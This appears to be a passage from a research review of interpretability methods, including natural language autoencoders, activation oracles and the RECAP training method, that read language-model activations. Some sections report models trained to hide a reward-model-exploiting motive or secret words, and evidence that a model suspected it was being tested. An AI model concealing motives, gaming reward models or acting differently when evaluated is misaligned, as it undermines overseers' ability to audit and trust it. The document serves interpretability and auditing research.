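Dingeto first tried to improve the verbalizer by rewarding it for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward rose, but mostly because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, and the claims did no better on an independent check. Pulling the model's activations towards their own reconstructions was worse, because it erased content that probes had been able to read.

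The remedy that worked changes the model under study. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) attaches small linear classifiers to the activations and trains them along with the model:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{language}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{content}}(\theta,\phi).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\phi$ for the classifiers' weights, and $w$ for the importance of readability. The developer chooses in advance which facts about the text the classifiers predict, such as which of 64 words occurred recently, and so in effect builds anchors into the model.

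In the story setting, new verbalizers trained on RECAP models described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. Results were weaker with Pythia-160M, where the verbalizer's words were true 44% of the time, up from 6% without RECAP. But 78% of its words affected the reconstruction, so many false words still carried information. When a fresh probe found as many of the words as the verbalizer did, it was right about 80% of the time, so the activation contained more than the text conveyed. RECAP increased prediction error by 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

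Only someone who trains the model can use RECAP, and it covers only the chosen content. Most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, though using them at every tenth step preserved most of it. Readable content may also have little effect on behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations directly, the model's output hardly changed.

Ordinary probes go out of date for a different reason. Dingeto found that probes fell to nearly chance level after 1,500 more training steps, although the activations still contained the information. An affine map between old and new activations for the same inputs, fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs, restored the probes in all nine cases tested, some of them between models trained from different seeds. Linear identifiability would predict this kind of relationship, though the theorem doesn't strictly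 apply here. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Someone monitoring a model in training would therefore have to realign the probes regularly, using activations from both the old and new versions.

### Identifying a state and describing it

A text with no private code may still explain an activation wrongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying a state and describing what it does. In its example, a text describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first description may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second is a claim about the state's role, and a false claim would earn the same score if it led to the same reconstruction.

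Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a state's role can also affect the reconstruction, but argue that such words are rewarded for moving the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not they are true. They interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the passage mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, which is the result a measure of closeness would produce. The experiment also tested only claims about the input, not claims about the model's reasoning.

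The argument is right about what the score can establish, but Anthropic's case for NLAs also rests on other evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers, which gave them a check on the NLA texts that could have failed.

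Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking a test. They read the activations at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 4% on transcripts of ordinary coding work. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised it, and steering the model away from the idea lowered it.

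Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave in the same way. This objection is strong against the realism test, which changes exactly those things, but less convincing against the steering test. The researchers made the steering vector by comparing a prompt that stated the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't, and formatting alone doesn't easily explain that result. But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing it is in one, and none of these experiments separates the two. The percentages aren't estimates of belief either. In a test about blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the model's own written reasoning did.

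In one experiment, the correct answer was known because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. To succeed, the auditor had to explain the behaviour as well as notice it, so at least some of the NLA's descriptions were correct.

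The verbalizer, however, started as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited that model's knowledge of reward-model biases and might have written about them from that knowledge rather than from the activation. The activation seems to have played some part, since NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. The source hardly matters to an auditor, but it affects what we can conclude about the activation's contents.

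Šekrst and Geld propose a check for individual claims. The researcher edits the part of the text that describes the state's role. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score gives that part no support. If it changes, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and sees whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. This would work for a claim like "the model is softening bad news" because it has visible consequences. It would help less with a claim about belief if rival descriptions predict the same behaviour.

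### Reading the activation or rebuilding the text

Another kind of reader, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as whether the text the model was processing is positive. It is trained on questions with known answers and, as Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes, on predicting the words before or after the activation. This training makes a correct answer hard to interpret, because the oracle may have read something about the model's reasoning, or it may have reconstructed the nearby text and worked out the answer from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the second possibility text inversion.

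A longer account of the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the oracle on identical words from different situations. Qwen 3 32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing a measurement, and the researchers took activations from neutral phrases that appeared in both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. This suggests that it relied on the words, although the activations at these phrases may not have encoded the difference. In another test, the oracle detected that a model had been steered slightly towards pirates before this showed in the model's writing, so it doesn't depend on text alone.

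The oracle's own knowledge causes a similar problem. The oracle was made from Qwen, and when the researchers asked whether Qwen was hiding facts about censored topics, the oracle's answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against both explanations in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four language models, each copy to conceal a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and read their activations with the original model's NLA, without retraining it. The NLA's texts named the right secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. Rebuilding the prompt couldn't produce three different answers, and the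 verbalizer had never learned which word belonged to which copy, so the information must have come from the activations.

This shows that NLAs can read information that isn't in the input. But a single word that a model has been trained to keep secret is easy to detect, and the readings at most positions still didn't reveal it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also recovered the secret word for most such models by verbalizing the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

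Reasoning that a model doesn't write out is harder to read from its activations. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* asked models to answer competition problems without writing any steps. On the 123 easiest problems, the NLA text for Gemma included the model's answer 84% of the time when the answer was correct, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Few of the texts resembled a line of reasoning. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent texts from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented texts produced reconstructions as accurate as those from the real text, so the reconstruction score is not evidence that the real text describes the model's own calculation.

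An activation reader that only reconstructs the transcript is of little use to an auditor who already has it. It would still be valuable to someone who intercepts hidden states passed between agents and has no transcript.

### Other models and fewer false readings

The model that describes activations can be different from the model that produced them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter that converts one model's activations into inputs for another model, which then answers questions about them. The adapter first learns to reconstruct the source text, which links the two models. Once the answering model has been trained, reading a new model requires only a new adapter. The paper presents the output as information that can be recovered from the activations, not as an explanation of what causes the model's behaviour.

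*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such readers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The universal verbalizer scored 0.49 out of 1 when Llama read its own activations and 0.44 when the smaller Qwen3-4B read them.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce false readings by using one model to rebuild the source text from the activation and another to answer questions using only the rebuilt text, so a person can inspect what the answer was based on. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. When Qwen3-4B read Llama's activations, the gist score reached 0.63, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier method, and the detail score rose from 0.53 to 0.62. But the training also raised the share of highly repetitive texts from 1.5% to 37%. It requires the source text to judge each reconstruction,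 and no such reference exists for claims about a model's reasoning.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses labels that go slightly beyond the input's wording. One of its tests gives a model English essays and checks whether the NLA reveals the writer's native language, which the model could infer but probably wouldn't state. But a verbalizer that rebuilt enough of an essay might infer the native language on its own.

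Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to improve the oracles by changing the training data, the number of layers read and the way activations enter the oracle. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became noticeably easier to use.

Confidence scores may help filter out wrong answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles answering freely were right 22% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 43% for Gemma-3-27B. In a forced-choice version, accuracy rose to 59% and 55%, respectively. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 96% for Gemma-3-27B.

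*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle fails to name. In its experiments, fine-tuned oracles failed to name certain concepts and were usually confident in their wrong answers. A linear probe could still find the missing concept inside the oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's middle and later layers restored the correct word. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a concept is absent from an activation just because the oracle doesn't mention it, even if the oracle is confident.
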